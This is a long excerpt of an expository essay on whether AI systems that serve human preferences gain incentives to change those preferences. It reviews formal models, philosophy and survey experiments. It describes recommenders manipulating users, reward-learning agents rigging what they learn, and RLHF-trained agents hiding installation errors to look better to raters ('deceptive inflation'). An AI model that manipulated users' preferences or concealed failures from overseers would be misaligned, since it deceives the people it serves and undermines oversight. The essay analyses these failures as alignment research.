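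*Final reward* evaluates the whole history by the preferences the person has at the end, on the grounds that people often understand their lives better in retrospect. But this ignores the objections of earlier selves, and an AI could gain by converting Bob even if it had only one step, because the Bob it produces will approve of what it did. In Derek's case, the best policy encourages him until the last step and then stops, presumably so that he gives up writing, recovers his old ambition and looks back on the poems with approval. Carroll and colleagues consider the usual form of RLHF for chatbots similar to this objective, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

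*Initial reward* uses the person's starting preferences throughout, which matches future pseudo-niceness. It works for natural Bob. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, the AI will keep showing him videos, and will convert him again if he recovers by chance. Asking him regularly what he wants may not end this lock-in, because influenced Bob will ask for more videos.

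An AI that ignores later preferences can still have a reason to change them, as Derek's case shows. His original ambition can be fulfilled only by making him a poet, so the AI encourages him, and it continues even though he now scores every step at −10. Carroll and colleagues show that such a gap between original and later preferences can be arbitrarily large. The reader who described future pseudo-niceness to Sotala expected it to freeze people's preferences, but it can also change those preferences and then ignore the new ones.

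In a smaller example, Charlie aims to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI acting on his original wish to drink two makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He then drinks two, which scores a perfect 0 by his original preferences but −5 by his new ones, because he is anxious and still misses his target.

A cooperative cooking game, in which a robot helps a human player, could produce both kinds of pseudo-niceness. In the version Carroll and colleagues describe, the player can put onions into pots or deliver finished soups, and comes to prefer whichever task they do. Each soup needs three onions but only one delivery, so a player who prefers adding onions can do their preferred task more often. If the player starts out caring only about deliveries, a robot that maximises real-time reward blocks the plates until the player starts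 adding onions and comes to prefer it. A robot that maximises initial reward may stop the player from ever putting an onion in a pot, in case they start to like it.

*Natural shifts reward* scores each step by what the person would have wanted at that time without the AI. This avoids lock-in, since people's own development still counts. It doesn't help Derek, who would have gone on dreaming of poetry. It also gives up any improvement beyond what would have happened anyway, which is a serious loss if the AI is meant to be a therapist or a teacher.

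*Constrained real-time reward* allows the AI only policies under which the person's cognitive state develops exactly as it would have without the AI. In most of the examples, doing nothing is the only policy allowed. Both this objective and natural shifts also need a definition of doing nothing, and for some products there isn't an obvious one. A news feed, for instance, has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news of the kind that users vote for as the feed's default, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

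*Privileged reward* evaluates everything by what the person wants in one chosen cognitive state. Idealised preferences could serve as this standard, if anyone could find out what they were. The designers would have to defend their choice, and even a good choice could lead to Derek's problem, in which the AI serves one self by turning the person into another.

The DR-MDP can represent people's wish for their preferences to keep evolving only indirectly, through the scores each self gives the AI's actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people explicitly score changes in their own reward functions. This would come closer to Sotala's amendment, but it would not settle which self's opinion of a change should count.

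### Long and short horizons

Bob's AI gained from influencing him only once it looked at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a deterministic setting in which a person has two possible cognitive states and one action moves them irreversibly from the first to the second. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average real-time reward per step after the change than it could by leaving the person unchanged, then over any long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person.

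The proof depends on the difference between a one-time loss and a repeated gain. If changing someone loses the AI 1,000 points but earns it one extra point at every later step, the gains exceed the loss after a little more than 1,000 of those steps. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he recovers when the AI leaves him alone, but the arithmetic is similar. If an easily satisfied state exists and the AI can reach it, the theorem shows that the points lost in getting there won't matter for a patient enough AI. It doesn't show that such a state always exists.

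This might suggest making AIs short-sighted, since a short horizon prevents some kinds of influence. An AI can't discover a ten-step plan in training that lasts only five steps, and it has no reason to start a plan whose reward would come too late to count. The shortest horizon is *myopic reward*, which counts only the present step.

But some influence raises scores at first and does damage later. In another of the examples, a recommender can show a user clickbait or ordinary news. Clickbait gets a higher score at first, but the user becomes disillusioned and then gives lower scores. A system that looks only one step ahead shows clickbait to every user who still trusts it, whereas one that looks further ahead has an incentive to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, but that a longer horizon may also allow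 a system to learn how to make users addicted.

The best horizon for preventing one kind of influence can therefore be the worst for preventing another. Even for a single kind, lengthening the horizon can first encourage influence and then discourage it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing gains one point per step. Influence is the better choice for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones.

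It is also hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender may choose one video at a time, but if it chooses the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, the rest of the session affects its choice. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a system on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy as one that plans over the whole session.

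### Changes that every self would accept

The last objective on the list, *ParetoUD*, permits influence but sets a condition on it. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

V(θ) ≥ V₀(θ) for every reachable θ

Among the policies that pass, the AI then picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. Under this rule, the AI compares each self's scores only with that self's other scores, so a point doesn't have to mean the same to every self.

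Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI could encourage either. Whichever career Taylor took up, Taylor would then prefer to have been encouraged towards it, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career, even though this will change what Taylor wants.

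For Bob, the rule permits only inaction. Natural Bob rejects any policy that includes the videos, and an objection from one self is enough to rule a policy out. Inaction always passes because it is the baseline against which each self judges a policy. The rule also requires Diana's trainer to leave her on the couch, because her tired self objects. Kanwal and Tran take this to show that caution makes alignment trivial unless designers can also judge whether a change of preference is good.

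Greater capability probably makes the difficulty worse. The rule gives a veto to every cognitive state that some policy could produce, and a more capable AI can produce more of them, including strange ones that nobody would enter without its help. If an AI could turn someone into a person who hated receiving any help, that possible person could block all of it, even if the AI never made that change. A more capable AI can also find better policies, such as a cure for a disease that every version of the patient wants gone. But each new state adds a condition that an acceptable policy has to meet, so agreement on the policies the AI already had can only become rarer.

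The obvious remedy is to ignore selves that could arise only through manipulation. This would make the rule much more useful, but the designers would then need a way to recognise manipulation, and ParetoUD was meant to work without one.

### An AI that influences what it learns

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI's designers already know all of a person's reward functions and how they change. A real assistant has to learn what people want while it acts, which gives it another way to make its task easier. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) had already analysed this problem with the example of a child who wants career advice.

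A child will ask one parent which career to pursue and adopt the answer as its goal. Banking is easier to succeed in than medicine, so adopting it earns the child 10 points, while adopting medicine earns 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it will ask its mother. It learns nothing from her answer, because it chose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*. In an *unriggable* process, the reward function the agent ends up with is, on average, the same whatever the agent does.

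An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process in some ways. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse this rule so that it gets the point if the other side wins. Whether or not it does, the agent is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

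The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not alter. If the child knows that both parents agree, but not which career they favour, asking either one only reveals the answer. Armstrong and colleagues also present a "counterfactual" method for making any learning process uninfluenceable.

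An AI that learns from people it can persuade does not automatically meet this condition. After a month of videos, the AI has partly shaped what Bob says he wants. His answer could be a fact for the AI to discover only if the designers specified which answer they meant, such as the one he would have given if the AI had never spoken to him. That specification protects the learning process, but it is close to natural shifts reward and would have the same problem in Derek's case.

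### Fixed preferences and limited observation

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) tests mathematically whether an AI trained to please someone whose preferences never change behaves well, as it should if changing preferences were the only obstacle. The person in the model has one fixed reward function and chooses between pairs of outcomes with the usual amount of noise. If the person can see everything that happens, enough of these choices determine the best policy. Lang and colleagues then study the case where the person sees only part of what happens.

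The person now has to guess what happened from what they can see, and they score that guess. RLHF therefore trains the AI to maximise how good its behaviour looks on average (J_obs in Lang and colleagues' notation) instead of how good it is (J).

In their main example, an AI installs drivers for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for calculations. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The AI can run the CUDA installation with a command that hides error messages. The person dislikes this, so a hidden failure loses 6 points instead of 5. The person sees only a log. If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, either the AI never tried to install CUDA or it failed and hid the error.

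Suppose the installation works half the time, and a person who sees such a log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure.

| Policy | True value, J | How good it looks, J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and show any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The honest attempt is best, but training favours hiding the errors. A visible failure scores −4 points in total. A hidden one is worth −5, but the person averages that with the 1 point they would give if the AI had stopped after the drivers, so they score it −2. The incentive would disappear only if the person were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure. When Lang and colleagues trained small simulated agents on this task with feedback from an artificial human, the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them where the theory predicted.

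A different failure occurs when the person is too suspicious. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the AI should stop after the drivers and collect its 1 point. If the person is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, they value stopping at −4.4. They correctly value an honest attempt at −2.5, so the AI attempts an installation that will almost certainly fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

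Lang and colleagues call hiding errors *deceptive inflation*. It makes people overestimate the AI more than they would overestimate the best policy, and approve of it more. Wasting effort to avoid suspicion is *overjustification*. It makes people underestimate the AI less than they would underestimate the best policy, but the true result is worse. Lang and colleagues prove that if a given state of the world always looks the same to people, and RLHF selects a worse policy over the best one, that policy has at least one of these faults.

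As *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates the result, an inferior policy can look best only if misjudgements in its favour make up for what it loses in true value. The closer two policies are in true value, the smaller the misjudgement that can reverse their order. In the example, hiding the errors loses half a point, and the person overestimates it by 1.5 points.

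In this model, what the person wants stays the same. The AI can deceive the person without intending to, because training favours whatever the person rates highly.

One possible repair is to tell the learning algorithm what the person could see and what they would have believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. The algorithm found the best policy in three of them but failed in the case shown in the table. There, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI hid errors, so the algorithm cannot infer from the person's choices how much they value each outcome. It could wrongly assign a high value to installations with hidden errors, and more feedback of the same kind would not correct this. Lang and colleagues also prove that when no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the person's beliefs cause only small mistakes about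 what the person wants.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 follow-up, suggests a simple version of this repair for cases where a person's only disadvantage is a limited view. Developers could train the reward model on what the person saw instead of on the full record. A reward model trained on the full record learns to connect the person's approval with events they knew nothing about.

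A more demanding remedy is for people to understand the AI itself. Lang and colleagues show that if a person knew the AI's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its effects, there would be no gap between how good its behavior seemed and how good it was, even if the person saw none of the results. They call this unrealistic, but it suggests why knowing how an AI makes decisions could help when people can't see its results.

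*RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF can go wrong whenever people are very uncertain about what has happened or what will happen next, so the problem isn't limited to hidden logs. It also applies when an assistant manages Alice's medication, even if she can read every line of her treatment plan.

### Whether preferences have to stay put

In these models, stable preferences are neither sufficient nor necessary for an AI to behave well. They are not sufficient because the person installing CUDA wants the same thing throughout and still rewards the AI for hiding its failures. Stable preferences are enough only under further conditions, such as the full observation and unlimited feedback that let RLHF identify the best policy.

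Preference fulfilment does not require fixed preferences, because people can change a great deal without their successive selves disagreeing about what the AI should do. The moody patient wants the same treatment every day. Taylor's possible selves disagree about the best career, but all accept some help. Preference fulfilment does require enough agreement among the selves the AI could bring about, and an objective that respects this agreement. Real-time reward is not such an objective, even when the selves agree enough.

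This makes the hope less fragile than if it required people to stay as they are, but it also means the hope depends on the AI's abilities. Even if a person's preferences are steady in ordinary life, an AI could still be able to change them. Surveys of how often people change their minds on their own would not show whether it could. That depends on how far a capable AI could shift people's preferences, and the risk also depends on whether its objective gives it a reason to.

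These results are proofs about small, invented worlds. They show that each failure can happen, but give little evidence of how often it will. They also leave out an AI that can both change what a person wants and mislead them about its work, a combination that might matter most. Carroll and colleagues let the AI change the person, but give its designers full knowledge of what the person wants at every stage. Lang and colleagues limit what the person can see, but keep the person's preferences fixed and don't let the AI report on its own work. They mention an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely tells them the savings are growing. Such an AI could also persuade its client to care less about money.

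## Philosophical arguments about which preferences should count

If an AI persuades a client to care less about money, the client may be content with an empty savings account. Most people would still say that the AI had let the client down, so they must be judging it by something other than what the client wants now. If philosophers could say what that standard is, an AI that aimed at it might behave well even if people's wants kept changing.

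### The fox and the grapes

Philosophers worried about people adjusting their wants to fit their circumstances long before chatbots existed. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of a starving fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are too sour to eat. Elster calls preferences formed in this way *adaptive preferences*. They are a problem for any theory that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. Such a theory implies that keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced that he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

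The preface to the reissue of Elster's *Sour Grapes* describes the extreme case in which people's wants adapt without limit. A rule to satisfy those wants would then give no guidance, because anything we did would satisfy them. Preference fulfilment would likewise give no guidance to an AI that could adjust people's wants at will.

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, in Elster's account, people's preferences change without their awareness, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. In the fable, nobody set out to change the fox's mind about the grapes. This suggests that an AI could change what people want without saying anything persuasive. If an assistant never finds Marta a cello teacher, for example, she may soon decide that she was never musical.

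It can also be sensible to stop wanting what one can't have. La Fontaine ends his version of the fable, which Elster quotes at the start of his chapter, by asking whether the fox didn't do better than complain. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives the example of a child who stops wanting to fly like a bird and is better off for it. She contrasts this with women she met in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, who had no electricity, teachers or bus service and did not think this was bad, since they had never known anything else. She distinguishes the two cases using a list of central goods that everyone is entitled to. An AI that followed her approach could legitimately encourage people to want things on the list, and whoever wrote the list would decide which preferences it encouraged.

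Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, objects that dismissing a person's preferences as adaptive risks dismissing her as a moral agent too. A list of goods can be used to justify two kinds of disrespect. The worse kind is forcing people to live by the list, which Nussbaum avoids because she wants governments to provide opportunities that people may decline. The other is refusing to recognise any worth in the preferences of people who reject the list, which a government can do without forcing anyone. Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences involves the second kind.

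Paternalism is a more serious objection when nobody can overrule the AI. An AI that accepts people's preferences as they are can satisfy them by getting people to want less. But if it may disregard any preference it classifies as adaptive, it can also disregard people's complaints about how it treats them.

One way to avoid writing a list is to look at how a preference arose. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, proposes that satisfying a preference improves a person's life only if the preference has no covert explanation, meaning one the person could not have been aware of. Marta's taste for three simple tunes would fail this test if it depended on her not noticing what the assistant was doing. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, had already objected to an earlier version of the idea, arguing that Colburn had not shown anything wrong with preferences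 formed covertly. Many harmless tastes do have causes their owners don't know about. Still, a ban on covert influence seems reasonable for an AI even if Bruckner is right about people, since an AI that hides its influence also prevents its overseers from correcting it. Somebody would then have to trace how each preference arose, and the AI would usually know far more about that than anyone else.

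### Past, present and future selves

Whether Marta's assistant should serve the cellist or the gardener depends partly on what kind of desire she had at fifty. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that are not. Most people who hope to play the cello at fifty-five want to do so only if they still enjoy it then. When a desire of this kind fades, nobody has grounds for complaint, and a caring assistant can stop acting on it. Carroll and colleagues based one of their examples on a would-be poet whose desire was of the other kind, because he wanted to write poems whether or not he would later care about them.

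Parfit's hardest case is a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the older one can't release her from it. Alice's assistant, which she told to refuse her future requests for burgers, is in the wife's position. If it follows Parfit's suggestion, the later Alice has no say over her own life.

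The philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person as a group of successive selves and wants each of them to have some say in the person's decisions. He writes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) that he struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected that becoming a parent would change what he valued. He proposes scoring each option by a weighted average of how the different selves value it, an approach he summarises in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021). Future selves get some weight because the decision affects them. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a blog post on the same theory, suggests that past selves may deserve some too, because their sacrifices may have put the present self in its current position.

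Some invented numbers show how the rule works. Suppose a childless man scores his present life at 7 out of 10 and adoption at 4. If he adopts, he will become someone who scores adoption at 9. If he doesn't, he will go on scoring his life at 7. Leaving out his past selves, and giving his present self a weight of w, the comparison is:

Adopt: 4w + 9(1 − w)  Stay childless: 7

With equal weights, adoption scores 6.5 and he should stay as he is. He should adopt only if his present self has less than 40% of the weight.

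Pettigrew's rule scores each option partly by the preferences of the future selves it would create, so an AI that can shape those selves can change which option wins. If it could turn the man into a parent who scored adoption at 20, adoption would win by 7.2 to 7 even if his present self had 80% of the weight. Capping every self's score at 10 would limit the problem, but adoption would still win whenever his present self had less than half the weight. Pettigrew designed the rule for people deciding about their own lives, who can't adjust their future selves so precisely. The weights would determine how much an AI could gain by changing someone, and the rule doesn't say who should set them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that any such average may miss what makes someone a single person, who plans a life as a whole instead of negotiating with their other selves as if they were strangers.

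Asking people which preferences they would prefer to have helps in some cases. Pettigrew imagines Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less, and could do so by spending more time with a light-hearted friend. An AI that helped Giang loosen up would be changing him at his own request, which is a clear case of legitimate influence. In other cases, people's preferences about their preferences would change along with the rest. Pettigrew expects that, as a parent, he would prefer parenthood and also prefer being a person who prefers it. He currently prefers not to be such a person, so the question of which preferences should count arises again for his preferences about preferences.

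Governments face a version of this problem when they *nudge* people, which means presenting a choice in a way that makes one option more likely without removing the others. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people nudged would judge afterwards that it had left them better off. Pettigrew describes a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get him to adopt a child. He comes to love the child and is glad of what the government did, even after he learns about it. The nudge therefore passes the test, and full disclosure wouldn't change that. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself raised this objection, which also applies to any AI that people judge by how they feel afterwards.

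Asking people beforehand as well would rule out the government's conduct in this example. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that this fix still fails in other cases.

### What a better-informed person would want

As Pettigrew restates it, Thaler and Sunstein's test depends on what people would say with all the relevant evidence, unlimited time and no irrational habits of thought, rather than on what they actually say. This makes it a test of idealised preferences, which philosophers had developed as an account of what is good for a person.

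Peter Railton gave the best-known version in *Moral Realism* (1986). His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk will make him worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who fully and vividly knows the first one's body and circumstances and reasons without error. This adviser doesn't need water himself, but he would want the actual Lonnie, in his present condition, to drink clear fluids. On Railton's account, that is therefore what is good for Lonnie.

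Idealising preferences works when people want the wrong thing because they have a fact wrong. An AI that aimed at their informed preferences would gain nothing by changing their passing wants. Lonnie's cravings can change from hour to hour, and an advertisement for milkshakes can strengthen them, but neither changes what his body needs. The same would hold for Alice's medication, provided the AI aimed at what she would want if she understood it.

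For bigger choices, it is less clear that a fully informed adviser would have one definite opinion, or could exist at all. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that comparing whole lives requires knowing what each is like from the inside, and that nobody can know some lives this way while also knowing the others. Part of living an Amish life, for example, may be not knowing what the alternatives are like. An adviser could try each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but would then have to recover all the memories at once and still judge soundly. Sobel also suggested that such an adviser might see our limited lives much as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

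In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati objects that a fully informed version of a person may lack the authority to say what is good for her. People respond to information differently depending on their character, and taking in enough of it would change their character too. If Marta absorbed the experience of a thousand other lives, she might become so different that her recommendations would be a stranger's. The stranger's greater knowledge doesn't automatically give the actual Marta a reason to accept them.

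Even modest idealisation requires decisions about what to correct. Pettigrew considers a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension and could be nudged to pay £200. The worker cares much less about his retired self than about his present self. If idealised, he would welcome the nudge if this attitude is an irrational habit, because idealisation would remove it, but not if it is one of his values. Economists and philosophers disagree about which it is, and Pettigrew asks whether to judge this by the nudger's theory of rational choice or by that of the person nudged. An AI would have to settle the same question before it could work out anyone's idealised preferences.

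In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that the first superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. In one example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. He wants the diamond, so giving him box B respects his wishes better than obeying him would. Yudkowsky's AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and those wishes would also determine how the extrapolation was done.

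This comes close to what Sotala's amended motive would need, since it leaves people's values free to grow. It doesn't rely on present wants staying fixed, but it does depend on where the extrapolation starts and how it proceeds. Suppose an AI has turned Marta into someone who prefers the radio. If more knowledge and thought would bring her to the same conclusions as the Marta who loved the cello, the change has not affected what the AI should aim for. If the two Martas would reach different conclusions, an AI that can choose the starting point can control the result. The order in which a person meets arguments could also affect the result, as it did for the creatures in Soares's example who approved every step. Nobody knows how far human values would converge if extrapolated this way, and Yudkowsky's proposal depends on that more than on what people want today. Designers could fix the starting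 point at a date before the AI had influenced anyone, but this would have the same drawbacks as the privileged reward in the formal models.

Overseers would also need to know whether the AI had got the answer right. If a far more capable AI tells Marta that long reflection would lead her to want to sell her house and live alone by the sea, she can't carry out that reflection to check. Pettigrew points out that nobody can give a person unlimited reasoning power or remove all their biases, so anyone who applies the nudge test has to judge for themselves what the other person would say. The AI would be doing the same, and its own freedom of action would depend on the answer.

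People could check some such reports. Lonnie can drink the water and notice that he feels better, and the man can open box B. Overseers could also ask an AI to predict, in a sealed record, what people will think after a year's study in which it plays no part, and then compare the predictions with the results. A good record would be evidence, as a doctor's past successes are. But it would come from small amounts of reflection by ordinary people, while the reports that matter most would concern reflection that nobody will ever carry out. Asking Marta whether the report sounds right wouldn't help much, since a persuasive AI could make almost any report sound right. Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome and could veto it but not change it. This would probably stop an obvious horror. But the judge could miss less visible faults, or veto a right outcome because it looked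 horrible to someone who hadn't done the extra thinking.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from clear how anyone would put coherent extrapolated volition into practice. They accept that appealing to informed preferences can handle changes in preferences that come from learning. But people also change through drift, by deliberately adopting a new way of life, or by adapting to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and their later preferences are then no better informed than their earlier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an AI should aim to meet the standards of its role instead of satisfying preferences. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant.

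Such an assistant still has to learn what its user wants, but it treats this as information it needs for the job. It doesn't assume that a preference from one part of someone's life carries over to another. When neither option is clearly better, it helps the person choose with full information and doesn't pretend to know the answer. It lets the person's values develop through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It may also refuse to harm others.

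By this standard, Marta's assistant failed her. A solicitor who talks a client out of caring about an inheritance has done a bad job, even if the client is happy afterwards. But the standard permits "normatively acceptable" ways of changing someone, so somebody has to decide which ways are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave this to negotiation among everyone affected. They favour agreements that can be justified to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject, an idea they take from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon.

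A public standard is harder for an AI to shift unnoticed than a private preference. An assistant can change one user's tastes in an evening without anybody noticing, but changing an agreed rule takes the consent of many people, some of whom don't use the assistant. This protection weakens if most of the negotiators rely on the same AI for advice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to adapt as norms evolve, and suggest that these systems might even help people negotiate new ones, so AI systems could influence the standard meant to govern them. Where no actual agreement exists, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let an AI follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to. An overseer would have as much trouble checking what people would agree to as checking a report of what Marta would want after long reflection.

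Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a way to remove one incentive to steer people. An assistant whose reward is summed over all the instructions it carries out has a reason to persuade its user to give easier ones. They suggest giving the assistant preferences with deliberate gaps. It could rank the ways of helping Marta once she has asked for cello lessons, and the ways of helping her once she has asked for a radio. But it would not rank a history in which she asks for lessons against one in which she asks for a radio, so it would have no reason to push her towards either. This addresses present pseudo-niceness more directly than any theory about which of Marta's selves counts. It doesn't prevent accidental influence, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it remains unclear how to build such preferences into a system at scale.

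Standards for a role also don't help people who can't tell whether the AI has met them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that raters in RLHF already judge answers against criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, rather than reporting what they themselves want as users. "Is this good assistance?" is a better question than "do I like this?", but a rater who can't follow Alice's treatment plan may answer either one wrongly.

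### Limits on how preferences may develop

Kanwal and Tran start from the assumption that AI systems will shape what people want whatever anyone decides, and ask how to keep that influence within bounds. In their scheme, an AI tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, subject to five limits:

- It should not increase conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, which run from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values.
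- The person should not reject the course of events when looking back on it at the end.
- The AI should not move the person's preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

Marta's current pseudo-nice assistant could meet most of these limits. She is at peace with herself and glad about how things turned out, and she need not believe anything false. If the assistant is confident about what she wants, the rule about keeping options open barely constrains it. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the limit on how far the AI may move her.

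To define it, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with those under a baseline policy. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the AI has to satisfy

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B  and  Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

where B is a total budget for influence. They intend δ to limit the speed of change, although the formula caps the distance from the baseline at any moment. The budget also has an odd effect, because it charges for a change at every step for as long as it lasts. A mild new interest one unit from the baseline uses up 100 units over a hundred steps. An obsession twenty units away that passes after four steps uses only 80, so δ would have to rule it out. The formula also compares averages, which means that an AI equally likely to make Marta fanatical about music or hostile to it could appear to have had no influence.

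Better formulas could probably fix these problems, but choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran say that it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, which would let an AI teacher change its pupils about as much as a good human teacher does. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is wrong where addiction, discrimination or violence already shapes the path people are on, since protecting their agency may then require interfering. They leave open the baseline, the size of the budget and which changes count as improvements. They argue that their framework at least makes these decisions explicit, but do not say who should make them.

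Kanwal and Tran want requirements to become stricter as a system's influence grows, which is right for a widening capability gap. But the limits apply to preferences and beliefs, which nobody observes directly. In their model, the AI infers these from what people say and do, so if overseers relied on its estimates, the AI would be measuring its own compliance. To check compliance independently, overseers would need to know how much people's preferences change without the AI, and how much of any further change the AI caused.

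## Experiments on how stable human preferences are

It is hard to measure how much people's preferences change without an AI, because researchers have to infer preferences from answers and choices, which can vary from day to day even when the person wants the same thing.

### Changing answers and changing preferences

A simple test of stability is to ask the same people the same question twice and calculate the correlation between their answers. A correlation of 1 means the first answers predict the second perfectly, and 0 means they don't help at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found quite low correlations on several political issues. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes his results to suggest that many people had no stable attitude to measure. People without an opinion may still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid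 looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

A low correlation can also mean that people have real preferences but report them carelessly, or that their preferences have changed. Asking again after different intervals helps to separate these two explanations. In a simple model,

r(t) = ρ · sᵗ

Here r(t) is the correlation between answers given t years apart, ρ is what the correlation would be if preferences stayed fixed and only the answers were noisy, and s is the correlation between people's actual preferences in one year and the next. Suppose ρ is 0.7. If preferences never change, s is 1 and the correlation is 0.7 after any interval. If s is 0.8, the correlation is 0.56 after one year and 0.45 after two. Noise lowers the correlation by the same amount at every interval, but real change lowers it more over longer intervals.

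If someone's preferences are steady but their answers are noisy, an AI that tries to fulfil those preferences can ask several times and average the answers. If their preferences drift, it has to keep asking. If they have no preference yet, the AI's question may create one.

People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. In experiments published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had people choose between pairs of bets and also put a price on each bet. In a made-up example, one bet offers an 80% chance of winning £5 and the other a 10% chance of winning £40, so both are worth £4 on average. People often chose the bet with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize, a pattern called *preference reversal*. An AI that learned from such a person's choices would rank the bets in the opposite order from one that learned from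 their prices, and more data of either kind wouldn't settle which ranking was right.

The usual model of noisy choice can represent a slight preference for one answer over another. But it doesn't distinguish a person who finds two answers equally good from one who has no view and clicks at random. It also doesn't show when the choice depends on something irrelevant, such as which answer came first.

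Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much inconsistent raters affect two collections of human ratings of the kind used in RLHF. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority judgment of whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would mostly have cancelled out, so the inconsistent raters leaned in some direction. Part of the shift could reflect a real difference in values between those raters and the rest, in which case removing them would exclude a group's views instead of correcting errors.

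Consistent answers can mislead too. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would answer consistently on a retest, but their disagreement would be about what "helpful" means.

### Defending choices they did not make

Some experiments test whether preferences stay stable over a few minutes by secretly changing a person's answer and watching whether they object. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current controversies such as government surveillance of email. The questionnaire was on a clipboard, with a slip of paper lightly glued over some of the statements. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to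 the back of the clipboard and exposed new statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to read people's email now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed to.

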